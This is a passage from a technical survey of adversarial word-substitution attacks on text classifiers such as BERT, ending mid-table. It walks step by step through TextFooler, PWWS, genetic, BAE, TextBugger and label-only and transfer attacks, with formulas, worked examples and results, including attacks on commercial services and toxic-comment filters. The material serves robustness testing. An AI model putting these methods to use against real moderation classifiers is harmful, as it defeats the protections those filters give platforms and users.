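Rules can only find errors in texts that contain the words they apply to, and rules from a surrogate model miss weaknesses that only the victim model has. Unlike a search, they also cannot combine edits to suit a particular text. A low failure rate therefore does not show that a classifier is robust. *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (Singh, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) describes the Wells Fargo group's next method, which first identifies the important parts of a text and then looks for similar words to replace them.

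Fixed rules also produce false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies fixed changes to inputs and checks whether the model's output changes as it should. Many of the apparent failures were false positives, partly because automatic checks misjudged the texts. Rerunning the tests did not help identify them, since about 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false ones occurred in all ten runs.

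Reusable attacks remain relevant to newer classifiers. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that when one language model handles many kinds of classification, strings added to the end of a text to attack one dataset or task can also work on others.

A tester should find replacement rules on one set of texts, have people check a sample of each rule's edits, and then apply the accepted rules to a separate set. Repeating the test with randomly chosen synonyms, while changing the same number of words, would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the rules.

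## Black-box attacks that use confidence scores

An attacker who can see the victim model's confidence scores can edit a text, submit it and check how far the confidence in the correct label has fallen. This requires neither the model's gradients nor ready-made rules. Most well-known attacks of this kind date from 2018 to 2020, and their published results are for BERT and older networks. Those results are useful for comparing the attacks but are poor evidence of how easily a classifier built today would fail.

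### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler measures the importance of each word by deleting it. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus i}$ be the text without word $i$. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of the word is the fall in confidence:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}).$$

If the deletion changes the label to $\bar Y$, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the new label:

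$$I_i = \left[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\right] + \left[F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\right].$$

The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and calculate its importance.
2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important remaining word, collect up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors and remove those with the wrong part of speech.
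4. Put each candidate into the text. Discard it if the sentence encoder gives too low a similarity, and otherwise query the victim model.
5. If any candidates change the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
6. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to try. For example, suppose a classifier labels "The slow plot ruins a decent film" negative with 90% confidence.

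| Deleted word | Confidence in negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| ruins | 40% | 1.00 |
| slow | 78% | 0.12 |
| plot | 86% | 0.04 |
| film | 88% | 0.02 |
| The | 89% | 0.01 |
| a | 90% | 0.00 |
| decent | 93% | −0.03 |

Deleting "ruins" changes the label to positive, so its importance is the fall of 0.50 in the negative score plus the rise of 0.50 in the positive score. The attack therefore starts with "ruins" and moves on to "slow". Suppose three candidates for each word pass the filters:

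| Replacement | Confidence in negative | Similarity to the original | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruins → wrecks | 88% | 0.98 | Dropped |
| ruins → spoils | 74% | 0.97 | Dropped |
| ruins → undermines | 61% | 0.96 | Kept, label unchanged |
| slow → sluggish | 64% | 0.95 | Dropped |
| slow → gradual | 38% | 0.91 | Changes the label |
| slow → unhurried | 47% | 0.94 | Changes the label, chosen |

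No replacement for "ruins" changes the label, so the attack keeps "undermines", which lowers the classifier's confidence the most. Two replacements for "slow" then change the label. "Gradual" lowers the confidence further, but "unhurried" keeps the text closer to the original, so the attack returns "The unhurried plot undermines a decent film". This took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. A reader would probably still call the sentence negative, though "unhurried" is less critical than "slow".

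Because the attack stops at its first success, the model often favors the wrong label only slightly. In one TextFooler example that Morris and colleagues list, "some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens", and BERT's prediction switched to positive with 50.4% confidence.

### The thresholds in the paper and in the program

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity between the old word's vector and the new one's, while Morris and colleagues give 0.5. The released program used 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7, according to a comment in the code of TextAttack, an open-source toolkit with its own version of TextFooler. The comment cites an analysis of the released program and some test results. Morris helped write TextAttack, so the toolkit and the paper by Morris and colleagues are not independent sources, but anyone can check the released program.

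The same code records an error that made TextFooler's sentence filter much stricter than its stated threshold implies. The filter should have measured similarity as $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between the two sentence vectors. With a minimum of 0.5, that formula would accept any angle up to 90 degrees and so reject very little. The program left out the division by $\pi$ and required $1-\theta \ge 0.5$, so the largest angle it accepts is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

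Two other settings loosen the sentence check again. TextAttack's version compares each edited text with the one just before the latest replacement, as the published algorithm does, so small changes can accumulate. It also skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words, which would exclude the seven-word review above and many of the film-review sentences in MR. A tester who reruns TextFooler should therefore report which program and thresholds they used, because citing the paper does not specify either.

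### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five test sets. Four are the usual ones, and the fifth, Fake, contains long news articles that the model must label as real or fake.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
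| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

These results were measured automatically, without human checks. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at five to eight per word. Older networks were even easier to fool. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero when only 3.5% of the words were changed.

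Accuracy remained higher on Fake because only one kind of error was easy to cause. Jin and colleagues could easily make the model call a real article fake, but they found it much harder to make it call a fake one real. An average over all labels can hide a difference like this, so a tester should report the success rate for each label separately.

To test how much TextFooler's word ranking matters, Jin and colleagues chose the words to change at random, while keeping the share of words changed and the method of choosing replacements the same. Random selection reduced BERT's accuracy to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% with the ranking. Under a fixed limit on edits, most of TextFooler's success against BERT therefore depends on finding the right words to change.

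Removing the sentence filter had a smaller effect. Accuracy on MR fell further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166, but the average similarity dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. In a review that called animated faces "very expressive", the unfiltered attack replaced "expressive" with "diction", while the filtered attack replaced it with "affective", which is better but still not a good substitute.

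### PWWS: ranking words by their best replacement

TextFooler ranks words before it tests any replacements, so it can start with an important word that has no useful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which tests the replacements first. For each word $w_i$ in the text $x$, it tries every WordNet synonym and keeps the one, $w_i^*$, that most lowers the confidence $P(y\mid x)$ in the correct label $y$. If $x_i^*$ is the text with that single replacement, its effect is

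$$\Delta P_i^* = P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x_i^*).$$

PWWS also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the fall in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The two numbers combine into a score that sets the order of replacement:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\;\Delta P_i^*.$$

Suppose a text has two replaceable words. Hiding the first lowers the confidence by 0.5, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by only 0.1. Hiding the second lowers the confidence by 0.1, and replacing it lowers it by 0.3. The exponentials turn the saliencies into weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so the scores are 0.06 and 0.12, and PWWS replaces the second word first. TextFooler would normally start with the first word. Because the exponentials shrink a fivefold difference in saliency to a 1.5-fold difference in weight, the effect of the replacement often decides the order in practice.

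PWWS then makes the chosen replacements in order until the label changes. It does not look for new synonyms after each step, so it cannot adjust when one replacement alters the effect of the next. It also swaps names, as the bigram attack by Yang and colleagues does.

Ren and colleagues compared the order in which PWWS replaces words with two simpler orders, using the same rule to choose synonyms each time. They attacked a convolutional network whose accuracy before the attack was 86.6% on IMDB and 90.6% on AG News.

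| Order of replacement | IMDB: accuracy after | IMDB: words changed | AG News: accuracy after | AG News: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the words appear in the text | 10.0% | 15.1% | 60.7% | 20.3% |
| By saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% | 59.7% | 20.2% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% | 56.7% | 16.8% |

The clearest gain is in the share of words changed on IMDB, though the name swaps may account for part of it. Ranking words by saliency alone barely improved on simple text order, whereas ranking brought a large benefit in TextFooler's test. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words the attack could change, while Ren and colleagues describe no such limit. The models and synonym sources also differed, so the value of ranking probably varies from one test to another.

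Two published examples show that the replacements vary in quality. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" in a headline about South Korea switched a network's label from Science/Technology to World, and any reader would accept the edit. In a film review, PWWS changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", which switched the label to negative. "Laughable" suggests ridicule, so the new label was partly justified.

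### The genetic attack

Both attacks so far are greedy because they make the best available replacement at each step and never undo it. They can therefore miss a combination of replacements that works. For example, replacing the first and third words on the list may fool the model, while replacing the second as well makes the attack fail.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to search many combinations of edits at once. The algorithm keeps 60 edited versions of the text and improves them by repeatedly mixing and altering them over at most 20 rounds, or generations.

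The basic edit picks a random word, with a preference for words that have many close neighbours. It takes the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours, keeps the four that a language model finds most likely in the context, and chooses the one that most raises the model's confidence in the attacker's target label. The attack makes one such edit to the original text 60 times to create the first generation. Each later generation takes three steps:

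1. Query the model on all 60 versions and stop if any of them has the target label.
2. Carry the best version over unchanged. Create the others by drawing pairs of parents, with a higher chance for those with more confidence in the target, and taking each word at random from one parent or the other.
3. Make one more basic edit to each new version.

Suppose one parent version of the earlier review replaces "ruins" with "spoils" and another replaces "slow" with "unhurried". Their child might have both replacements, just one, or neither, so the attack can drop an earlier edit that turned out not to help.

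Against a recurrent network on IMDB reviews of at most 100 words, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy attack that repeated the same basic edit succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Neither attack could change more than 20% of a text. The comparison isolates the benefit of keeping a population, but the greedy attack picked its words at random, so it was a weaker baseline than TextFooler would have been. When 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of 100 successful examples, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

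The drawback is the number of queries. Each generation needs about 60 queries to score the versions and another 240 to choose among four candidates for each version. A run that lasts all 20 generations therefore needs about 6,000.

### BERT-ATTACK, BAE and CLARE

Three attacks from 2020 keep the greedy approach but get their replacements from a masked language model. *BERT-ATTACK* measures importance by masking each word instead of deleting it, so the sentence keeps its structure. It then tries to replace only the most important words, up to a set percentage. One pass of BERT over the original text supplies the candidates for every position, and this pass does not count as a query to the victim model.

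BERT splits a rare word into pieces, so the attack combines the predictions for each piece and ranks the combinations by the likelihood BERT assigns them. Ten predictions for each of three pieces give 1,000 combinations.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. All the figures come from *BERT-ATTACK*. (Its figure of 743 queries for TextFooler on Yelp differs from the 827 that Jin and colleagues report.)

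| Test set | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) | 31.0% (6,137) |
| IMDB | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) | 45.7% (6,493) |
| AG News | 10.6% (213) | 12.5% (357) | 51% (3,495) |

BERT-ATTACK also changed fewer words, for instance 4.1% on Yelp compared with 12.8% for TextFooler. Its search is almost the same as TextFooler's, so the difference must come mostly from its candidate words and looser filters. The genetic attack looks weak here partly because it accepts only closer synonyms. Its IMDB figures also come from only 50 texts.

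BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), introduced at about the same time, can insert words as well as replace them. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them. To replace a word, it masks the word and takes BERT's top 50 predictions as candidates. To insert one, it adds a mask next to the word and fills it the same way. Replacements must have the same part of speech as the original word, and all edits must pass a sentence-similarity filter. The paper gives the minimum similarity as 0.8. Chiang and Lee's overview gives 0.936, which is $1 - 0.2/\pi$ rounded to three places, so it probably comes from the same kind of conversion as TextFooler's threshold.

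The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each version of the attack.

| Test set | Before | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Replace or insert | Replace, then insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

When BAE could only replace words, it lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of seven test sets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's replacements are less likely to fool a BERT classifier because they are words BERT already rates as probable in that context, but they did not test this. The versions that could both replace and insert words were much stronger, so most of BAE's advantage over TextFooler on BERT comes from having a second kind of edit.

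Insertions also inflate the sentence encoder's similarity scores, because they leave every original word in place. On MR, the average similarity was 0.96 for insertions and 0.87 for replacements. But on three test sets, people recognised the original sentiment in 84.3% to 85.2% of texts with replacements only, and in 79.3% to 83.8% of those with both replacements and insertions. They also found the texts with both less natural. One insertion attack turned "This film offers many delights" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights".

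CLARE, the third of these attacks, uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and adds merging as another kind of edit. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* lists CLARE's operations as replace, insert and merge. A merge replaces two neighbouring words with one, as when "very good" becomes "great". Merging allows natural rewordings that one-for-one replacement cannot produce. It also changes the length of the text, so a tester has to decide how to count the changed words before comparing CLARE with the other attacks.

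### TextBugger and commercial services

The attacks above change only whole words. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, mixed word replacement with misspellings and tried the result on commercial services. For each important word, TextBugger generates five variants:

- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a missing letter ("folish")
- two swapped letters ("fooilsh")
- a similar-looking or neighbouring character ("fo0lish")
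- a nearby word from the GloVe vectors ("silly")

The attack keeps the variant that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat every word outside it as the same unknown word.

TextBugger saves queries on long texts by ranking whole sentences first. It submits each sentence alone, drops those that get a different label from the full text, and starts with the remaining sentence that gets the highest confidence. In a 200-word review with ten sentences of equal length, this takes ten queries, plus 20 to rank the words of the top sentence. TextFooler would use 200 queries, deleting each word in turn, before its first replacement. TextBugger's sentence ranking is reliable only if the model classifies a sentence alone much as it does in context, which may not be true for a sentence such as "It never does."

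The table gives results for IMDB reviews on four sentiment services. The last column shows the success rate after a spelling checker corrected the altered texts.

| Service | Accuracy before | Success rate | Words changed | Success rate after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
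| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |

These figures describe the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which replied that they would fix it in the next version. The effect of the spelling checker still matters. It removed more than two-thirds of the successes, so most of them depended on misspellings. Word replacements were among the least used edits, and the checker corrected fewer than 10% of them because they are correctly spelled words. A test of meaning-preserving attacks should switch off TextBugger's character edits or count them separately.

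### GAversary: more successes, looser edits

In 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* returned to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It stores each version of a text as a list of positions and replacement words, starting with up to five changes per version. To alter a version, it picks a random word other than a stop word, looks for vectors that suit the four words on either side, and chooses the replacement that moves the model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

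The tests compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, the gradient-ranking attack by Yoo and Qi. The table shows the comparison with BAE.

| Victim model and test set | Accuracy before | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed, BAE | Words changed, GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
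| Convolutional network, AG News | 91.6% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

The fall from 76.8% to 5.8% is a success rate of 92%, compared with 64% for BAE. But GAversary changed 1.5 to 2 times as many words, and it lacked BAE's sentence-similarity limit and part-of-speech filter. The results do not show that genetic search is better than BAE's greedy search, since an attack with fewer restrictions should succeed more often whatever search it uses.

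Without these filters, GAversary made some poor replacements. It changed a review's praise for "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to an "emphatic, naturally whopping piece", and in another review it changed "over the screen" to "over per screen". BAE's filters did not guarantee good replacements either, since BAE changed "powerful" to "short" in the first review. The paper includes no human ratings. It reasonably recommends GAversary for tests meant to expose as many weaknesses as possible, even with unrealistic texts.

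GAversary's reported query count is surprisingly low, averaging 92 per text against the convolutional network on MR, compared with 59 for BAE. The paper's settings list a population of 20, although its main text gives 60. Even 20 versions with five changes each require 100 edits before the first generation is complete. Each edit requires comparing candidates by their effect on the model, so the reported count may leave out some of those comparisons. It is safer to measure queries on one's own system before choosing GAversary for its efficiency.

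### When a slower search is worth its queries

For a text with $n$ words and $m$ candidates for each, TextFooler needs roughly one query for the original, $n$ for the deletions and $m$ for every word it tries to replace. PWWS needs about $nm$ just to find the best synonym for each word. With 20 words, ten candidates per word and three attempted replacements, TextFooler needs about 51 queries and PWWS more than 220. However, WordNet usually has only three or four synonyms for a word, which reduces the PWWS total to about 90.

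Greedy search with a ranking is the sensible default, especially for long texts or paid services. Sentence ranking and better search methods can further reduce the number of queries. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) report cutting the average number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30. An attack that needs 1,134 queries would then need between 38 and 378. A query limit that stops TextFooler may therefore not stop an attack that uses fewer queries.

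Genetic search makes sense for developers who can query their own model many times and want to know whether a greedy attack has missed anything. The gain is usually small. Under TextFooler's constraints, Morris and colleagues found that genetic search raised the success rate against BERT on MR from 91.1% to 95.0% but used 42 times as many queries. Running the greedy attack on every text, and the genetic search only on texts where the greedy attack fails, takes far fewer queries than running the genetic search on all of them. Out of 1,000 correctly classified texts, about 90 would be left for the genetic search.

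When strict filters leave few candidate replacements, a tester can use a simpler method and try every combination. If only five words in a text have acceptable replacements, with two candidates each, there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$ altered versions. Testing them all takes far fewer queries than a full genetic run and, unlike a failed greedy or genetic search, shows whether any combination of those candidates causes a misclassification.

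All of these searches need scores that respond to small edits, so a tester who controls the model should first apply the temperature correction that Raina and colleagues recommend. Running several attacks on the corrected model takes little extra programming because TextAttack provides ready-made versions of 24 published attacks. The tester still has to apply the same filters to each attack before comparing their success rates.

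## Black-box attacks with labels only or without queries

Many classifiers in use never show their scores. A social network's filter publishes or blocks a comment, and the commenter sees only that result. Saxena (2020) notes in *TextDecepter* that commercial language services return scores, but a platform that screens for toxic comments does not pass them on.

If the classifier returned scores, TextFooler could rank the words of the invented review "The slow plot ruins a decent film" by importance. With labels only, deleting "ruins" changes the label from "negative" to "positive", but deleting any of the other six words leaves it unchanged, so "slow" looks no more important than "a". None of the three replacements for "ruins" changes the label either, so the attacker can't tell that "undermines" came closest to changing it.

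Saxena gets around this by testing word replacements in a shorter text that is closer to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a negative review has five sentences, two of which the classifier labels positive on their own. The attack joins those two and adds negative sentences until the label of the mixture becomes negative. The mixture is probably only just negative, so one replacement can flip its label even if the same replacement doesn't change the label of the full review. The attack collects such replacements until together they flip the full review, then restores every original word it can without undoing the flip.

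On IMDB this cut BERT's accuracy from 88.3% to 30.9%. When Saxena accepted only replacements that changed BERT's label for the whole review, accuracy fell only to 63.2%. The full attack took about 1,720 queries per review, and the number of sentence combinations can double with each extra sentence. The attack also assumes that the sentences' effects add up, which is false when a sentence depends on the one before it.

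### Starting from a text the model already gets wrong

Most later label-only attacks follow Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, who begin at the other end. They first make an altered text that the model gets wrong, however clumsy it is, and then repair it. During the repair, the attacker needs the model only to confirm that the label is still wrong. The number that guides the search is the text's similarity to the original, which the attacker computes with a sentence encoder at no cost in queries. The attack has three stages:

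1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and must have the right part of speech. Give up once 30% of the words have changed.
2. Put each original word back by itself and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Make those restorations in order, starting with the one that gives the highest similarity, and stop before the correct label returns.
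3. Use a genetic search to exchange the remaining replacements for closer synonyms, keeping only versions that the model still gets wrong.

Ignoring the 30% limit, suppose the random start turns the invented review into "The gradual storyline undermines a decent movie", which the classifier labels positive. Restoring "plot" or "film" leaves the label positive, but restoring "slow" or "ruins" changes it back to negative. The second stage therefore ends with "The gradual plot undermines a decent film". In the third stage, "sluggish" and "unhurried" are both closer to "slow" than "gradual" is, but "sluggish" brings back the correct label, while "unhurried" keeps the wrong one. The attack ends with "The unhurried plot undermines a decent film", the same text that TextFooler found using scores.

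Maheshwary and colleagues switched off the later stages to measure what each contributes against BERT.

| Stages used | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 0.57 |
| Start and restoring | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 0.74 |
| Start and genetic search | 4.2% | 0.81 | 7.2% | 0.74 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 0.80 |

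The complete attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, while TextFooler, which has access to scores, cut it to 13.6%. This does not mean that labels are more useful than scores, because TextFooler rejects any edit that makes the text too dissimilar from the original, whereas this attack raises similarity as far as it can and accepts the result. Maheshwary and colleagues also leave query counts out of the comparison.

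### TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack

The genetic search uses many queries because it has to check the label of every version it creates. Three later attacks keep the random start and replace the last stage with a more directed search.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) represents all the replacements as a table of vectors, in which each row is the shift from an original word's vector to its replacement's vector. The search adjusts these shifts to keep the whole text similar to the original, keep each replacement close to the word it replaces, and change as few words as possible. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also searches among vectors. It moves the text towards the point where the label changes, estimates a gradient there from random samples, and uses the gradient to choose real words. Both attacks use queries to make estimates that may be wrong.

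*HQA-Attack* improves the restoring stage as well. Each restored word changes the effect of restoring the next, so the attack recalculates the similarities every time instead of fixing the order at the start. For each replacement that remains, it then takes three steps:

1. Try five random synonyms and keep the one that gives the highest similarity while the label stays wrong.
2. Measure the similarity that five neighbours of this word would give, and work out which direction among the word vectors raises it.
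3. Move to the synonym that lies most nearly in that direction and keeps the label wrong.

If the word from the first step has vector $v$ and gives similarity $s$, and its neighbours have vectors $v_j$ and give similarities $s_j$, the direction is

$$u = \sum_j \frac{s_j - s}{\sum_l |s_l - s|}\,(v_j - v).$$

Suppose there are two neighbours instead of five, and $v = (1,1)$ has a similarity of 0.80. The neighbours are $(2,1)$, with a similarity of 0.86, and $(1,2)$, with 0.78. The differences are 0.06 and −0.02, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25 and the direction is $(0.75, -0.25)$. The attack moves towards the first neighbour and slightly away from the second. The second step needs no queries because it requires no label.

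The next table gives the average similarity and share of words changed against BERT, with 1,000 queries per text.

| Attack | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 0.63, 14.5% | 0.61, 17.8% | 0.83, 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.67, 11.9% | 0.63, 15.8% | 0.85, 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 0.62, 14.6% | 0.63, 16.1% | 0.84, 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.74, 11.1% | 0.74, 11.0% | 0.89, 3.6% |

On each test set, all four attacks left BERT with the same accuracy, which ranged from 0.1% to 2.8% across the test sets. The accuracy is the same because the attacks share the random start, which alone determines whether an attack succeeds. The success rate therefore cannot be used to compare the attacks, and it would be close to 100% even if the repair did not work at all.

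The direction step is complex but adds little. In a test on a convolutional network, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.931 on IMDB. Replacing the direction step with a random choice among synonyms that kept the label wrong, after restoring, gave 0.922, while leaving out the restoring gave 0.729. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports results close to HQA-Attack's without estimating a direction. The attack finds one synonym that keeps the label wrong, then tries the synonyms near it, starting with the closest to the original word. Against BERT, it reached a similarity of 0.735 on MR and 0.909 on IMDB.

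On Google's sentiment service, with 350 queries for each of 100 MR texts, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.82, TextHoaxer 0.76 and LeapAttack 0.73.

### Smaller budgets and stricter limits

A thousand queries is a high limit for a film-review sentence. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared the attacks at lower limits, counting the queries that the random start uses. Their attack, LBA, can return to a word it has already changed. It also keeps a tally of the positions whose changes led to wrong labels, and uses it to skip unpromising versions without querying the model. The table shows the share of words the attacks changed when targeting BERT.

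| Test set and budget | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 queries | 15.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 8.8% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

HQA-Attack changed more words than TextHoaxer in three of the four rows. One of these was IMDB at 1,000 queries, where HQA-Attack's own paper reports it well ahead of TextHoaxer. The ranking of the older attacks evidently depends on details of the test.

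A small query budget also damages meaning. *HQA-Attack* and *LBA* each had ten volunteers judge 50 MR texts altered by HQA-Attack. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 87.4% of the time in *HQA-Attack*, but only 65.2% in *LBA*, which limited the attack to 100 queries. LBA's own altered texts reached 70.4%. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two papers report similar figures for HQA-Attack, 88.6% and 88.3%. The most likely explanation for the gap on MR is that the attack ran out of queries before it had repaired its random start, so roughly a third of its "successes" had changed sentiment for people too.

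Success rates become informative once the test sets limits on the edits. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, accepted a text only if it changed at most 10% of the words, had a similarity of at least 0.9 and took no more than 1,000 queries. These are the success rates against DistilBERT:

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 31.6% | 12.9% | 19.0% |
| LeapAttack | 18.7% | 15.4% | 52.0% |
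| TextHoaxer | 36.6% | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 73.9% |
| Three attacks in turn | 44.8% | 36.8% | 75.1% |

*LimeAttack* (2023) edits the original text directly instead of starting from a random change, because a poor start limits what the repair can achieve. It did badly here but beat the other single attacks when Chen and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5 as a classifier without training it for the task. The last row shows results for a chain of three attacks, HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker, run in that order. Each attack starts again from the original text and has only the queries that the earlier attacks left unused. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) learns which words matter from the swaps that have flipped the label so far.

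Even these limits let bad edits through, such as a film review that begins with "smoothly speaking". The 10% limit also rules out any change to a text of fewer than ten words, so the rates on short texts depend partly on how many such texts the sample contains.

### Why edits made for one model often fail on another

Label-only repair works poorly for transfer attacks, which must build their altered texts on surrogate models. Maheshwary and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT, then tested them on a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 85.0%. Their strongest transfer on IMDB used reviews altered against a recurrent network, which lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 73.6%.

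The repair probably explains much of this, because it removes every change that isn't needed to fool the first model, leaving a text that only just fools it. A second model with a slightly different decision boundary will still classify the text correctly. A good transfer attack should therefore fool several surrogate models at once, and by a clear margin.

### How SEP-Attack builds its texts

*SEP-Attack* uses four surrogates. Against BERT they are ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, plus a recurrent and a convolutional network. The attacker owns them all and so can read their scores. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack computes

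$$\delta(x, y, w) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\left(M_n(x,y) - \max_{y'\neq y} M_n(x,y')\right),$$

where $M_n(x,y)$ is surrogate $n$'s confidence in label $y$ and $w_n$ is its weight. The bracket is the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival, and the attack tries to make $\delta$ as low as possible. Suppose there are only two surrogates, with leads of 0.8 and −0.2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.60, and the search concentrates on the first surrogate. With the weights exchanged, $\delta$ is zero and the second one dominates.

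The attacker doesn't know which surrogate the victim resembles most, so SEP-Attack runs the search with four different sets of weights. It picks them from a larger random collection with a determinantal point process, a method of sampling that favours varied sets. The chance of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the table of dot products between its members. For the pair $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ the determinant is 0.01, and for $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ it is 0.64, so the second pair is 64 times as likely. (The published formula divides by the determinant for the whole collection, which is zero whenever the collection has more members than there are surrogates. The standard formula adds 1 to each diagonal entry first.)

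For each set of weights, the attack goes through these steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn to see how far $\delta$ falls, and draw an order of replacement that favours the important words.
2. Follow that order, giving each word the synonym that lowers $\delta$ most, until 20% of the words have changed.
3. Put original words back, each time choosing the one whose return leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the text is within the real limit of 15%.

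In a 50-word text, the attack changes ten words and then restores three. It changes too many words at first because the first ranking is unreliable. Deleting a word disturbs the rest of the sentence, and every later replacement alters the effect of the others. Once all ten changes are in place, the attack can measure directly which ones contribute least.

Four sets of weights and ten rounds give 40 candidate texts. SEP-Attack ranks them by the average $\delta$ of their neighbours, with equal weights for the surrogates, and sends the best ten to the victim. A candidate's neighbours are versions of it with one of the replacements exchanged for the synonym closest to the original word. If a candidate fools the surrogates but its neighbours do not, its success depends on one exact wording and may not carry over to the victim. For example, if candidate A has a $\delta$ of −0.5 and its neighbours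 average 0.1, while candidate B has −0.3 and its neighbours average −0.25, the attack ranks B above A. The number of neighbours is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a text of up to 50 words has one.

### Ten tries against a hundred queries

An attack counts as successful if any of the ten texts fools the victim. The paper compares the attack with search attacks given 100 queries per text, and with two other transfer attacks also given ten tries. One applies the word rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from surrogates, and the other runs TextFooler on a group of surrogates. The table shows the success rates against BERT on 500 texts from each test set.

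| Attack | Queries | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
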